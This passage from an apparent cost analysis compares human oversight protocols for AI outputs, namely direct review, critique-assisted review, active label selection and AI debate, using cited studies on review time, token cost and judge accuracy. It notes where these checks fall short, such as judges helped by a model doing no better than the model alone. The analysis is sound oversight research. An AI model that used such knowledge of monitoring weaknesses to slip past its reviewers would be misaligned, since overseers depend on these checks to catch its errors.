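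*Confirmation bias* reports a preliminary experiment in which people with help from GPT-3.5 were no more accurate than the model alone. GPT-3.5 answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for people who could consult it and 73% for people who also saw short arguments for both answers. The model is old, but the result shows that adding a human judge doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The extended version of the paper also says its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol with a modern frontier model did better than people who simply consulted the model.

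Measuring the differences in accuracy can cost more than choosing the wrong protocol. To distinguish a missed-error rate of 5% from one of 7.3% by the usual statistical standards, a developer would need to audit about 1,700 outputs per protocol. At $100 each, two separate audits would cost $340,000, whereas assisted review and debate differ by $230,000. Auditing the same outputs under both protocols would cost less, and the results could inform later tasks. But experts in the GDPval study agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the audit might not be accurate enough to detect a gap of two points.

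### The inputs with the least support

#### Labels saved by active selection

The tenfold reduction in labels has weak support. Asghari and colleagues measured it with simulated labels and report that earlier studies found twofold to fivefold reductions. Active selection costs less than assisted review only if experts label fewer than 3,333 outputs, which requires at least a threefold reduction.

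Studies closer to ordinary review have found smaller savings. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures when people, AI and automatic controllers work together, 300 labels chosen by uncertainty matched 400 chosen at random. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a tool that cited its sources and gave its confidence let reviewers skip about half its outputs and usually kept errors within a set limit. Reviewing 49% of the outputs in this task would cost $490,000 before token costs, more than assisted review.

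Active selection can even add work. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) simulated ways of choosing which CVs to label for a tool that ranks job applicants. To find 95% of the relevant applicants, a hiring committee had to screen 81.7% of the CVs when the tool chose uncertain ones to label, compared with 69.1% with random labels and 65.3% with no labels. The uncertain CVs were mostly irrelevant, so people spent time labelling them but found few relevant applicants.

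#### Time saved by critiques

The assumed two-thirds saving from critiques is also optimistic. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the assistant reduced review time by 24% to 34%, depending on the legal requirement. With a 25% saving, assisted review would take 45 minutes per output, for a total of $770,000 and 75 working hours. It would miss the one-week deadline, and debate would be the cheapest protocol that met it. The 100 experts could finish on time only if each review took no more than 24 minutes. Earlier experiments with model critiques mostly showed that reviewers found more errors, not that they finished sooner.

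#### Time and tokens for debate

The estimate of human time for debate is too low by published standards, and the token estimate may be much too high. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes per debate. At that pace, 10,000 debates would need 1,833 expert hours, more than the cap of 1,500, so none of the four protocols would meet both limits. The token price at which debate costs the same as assisted review would also fall to about $3.13 per million.

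Elasky and colleagues' debates used about 36,000 to 108,000 tokens each, not counting the first answer. At 108,000 tokens and the original five minutes of judging, debate would cost about $94,000, less than even active selection. Long outputs would probably need more tokens than their logic puzzles and short programs did, but 5 million is at least 46 times what they used. Their slowest set-up took about 25 minutes per debate. At the same number of tokens per minute, a 5-million-token debate would take about 19 hours, so the assumed total of 10 hours is possible only if much of each debate can run in parallel.

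Accepted errors can cost more than the debate itself. On the logic puzzles with Gemini models, the AI judge accepted a wrong answer in 8.3% of all cases after a debate, compared with 18.3% when only one side argued. If each accepted error cost $1,000, errors after debate would add an average of $83 per output, more than the $58 assumed for running and judging the debate.

#### Time for direct review

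The estimate assumes an hour for direct review, but the actual time depends heavily on the kind of work. Experts in the GDPval study took an average of 109 minutes, or $86 in wages, to review a piece of work. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 judgments of legal work from 51 lawyers in about 242 hours, or roughly five minutes per judgment. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes checking whether an AI had completed a project. According to the paper, glaring errors made this easy at the time, but reviews will probably take longer as AI work improves.

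Direct review would cost $1.8 million at 109 minutes per output and $83,000 at five minutes. At five minutes, neither critiques nor debate would be worth their assumed cost. The cost of active selection would also fall, to about $28,000, because its experts spend as long on each label as direct reviewers do.
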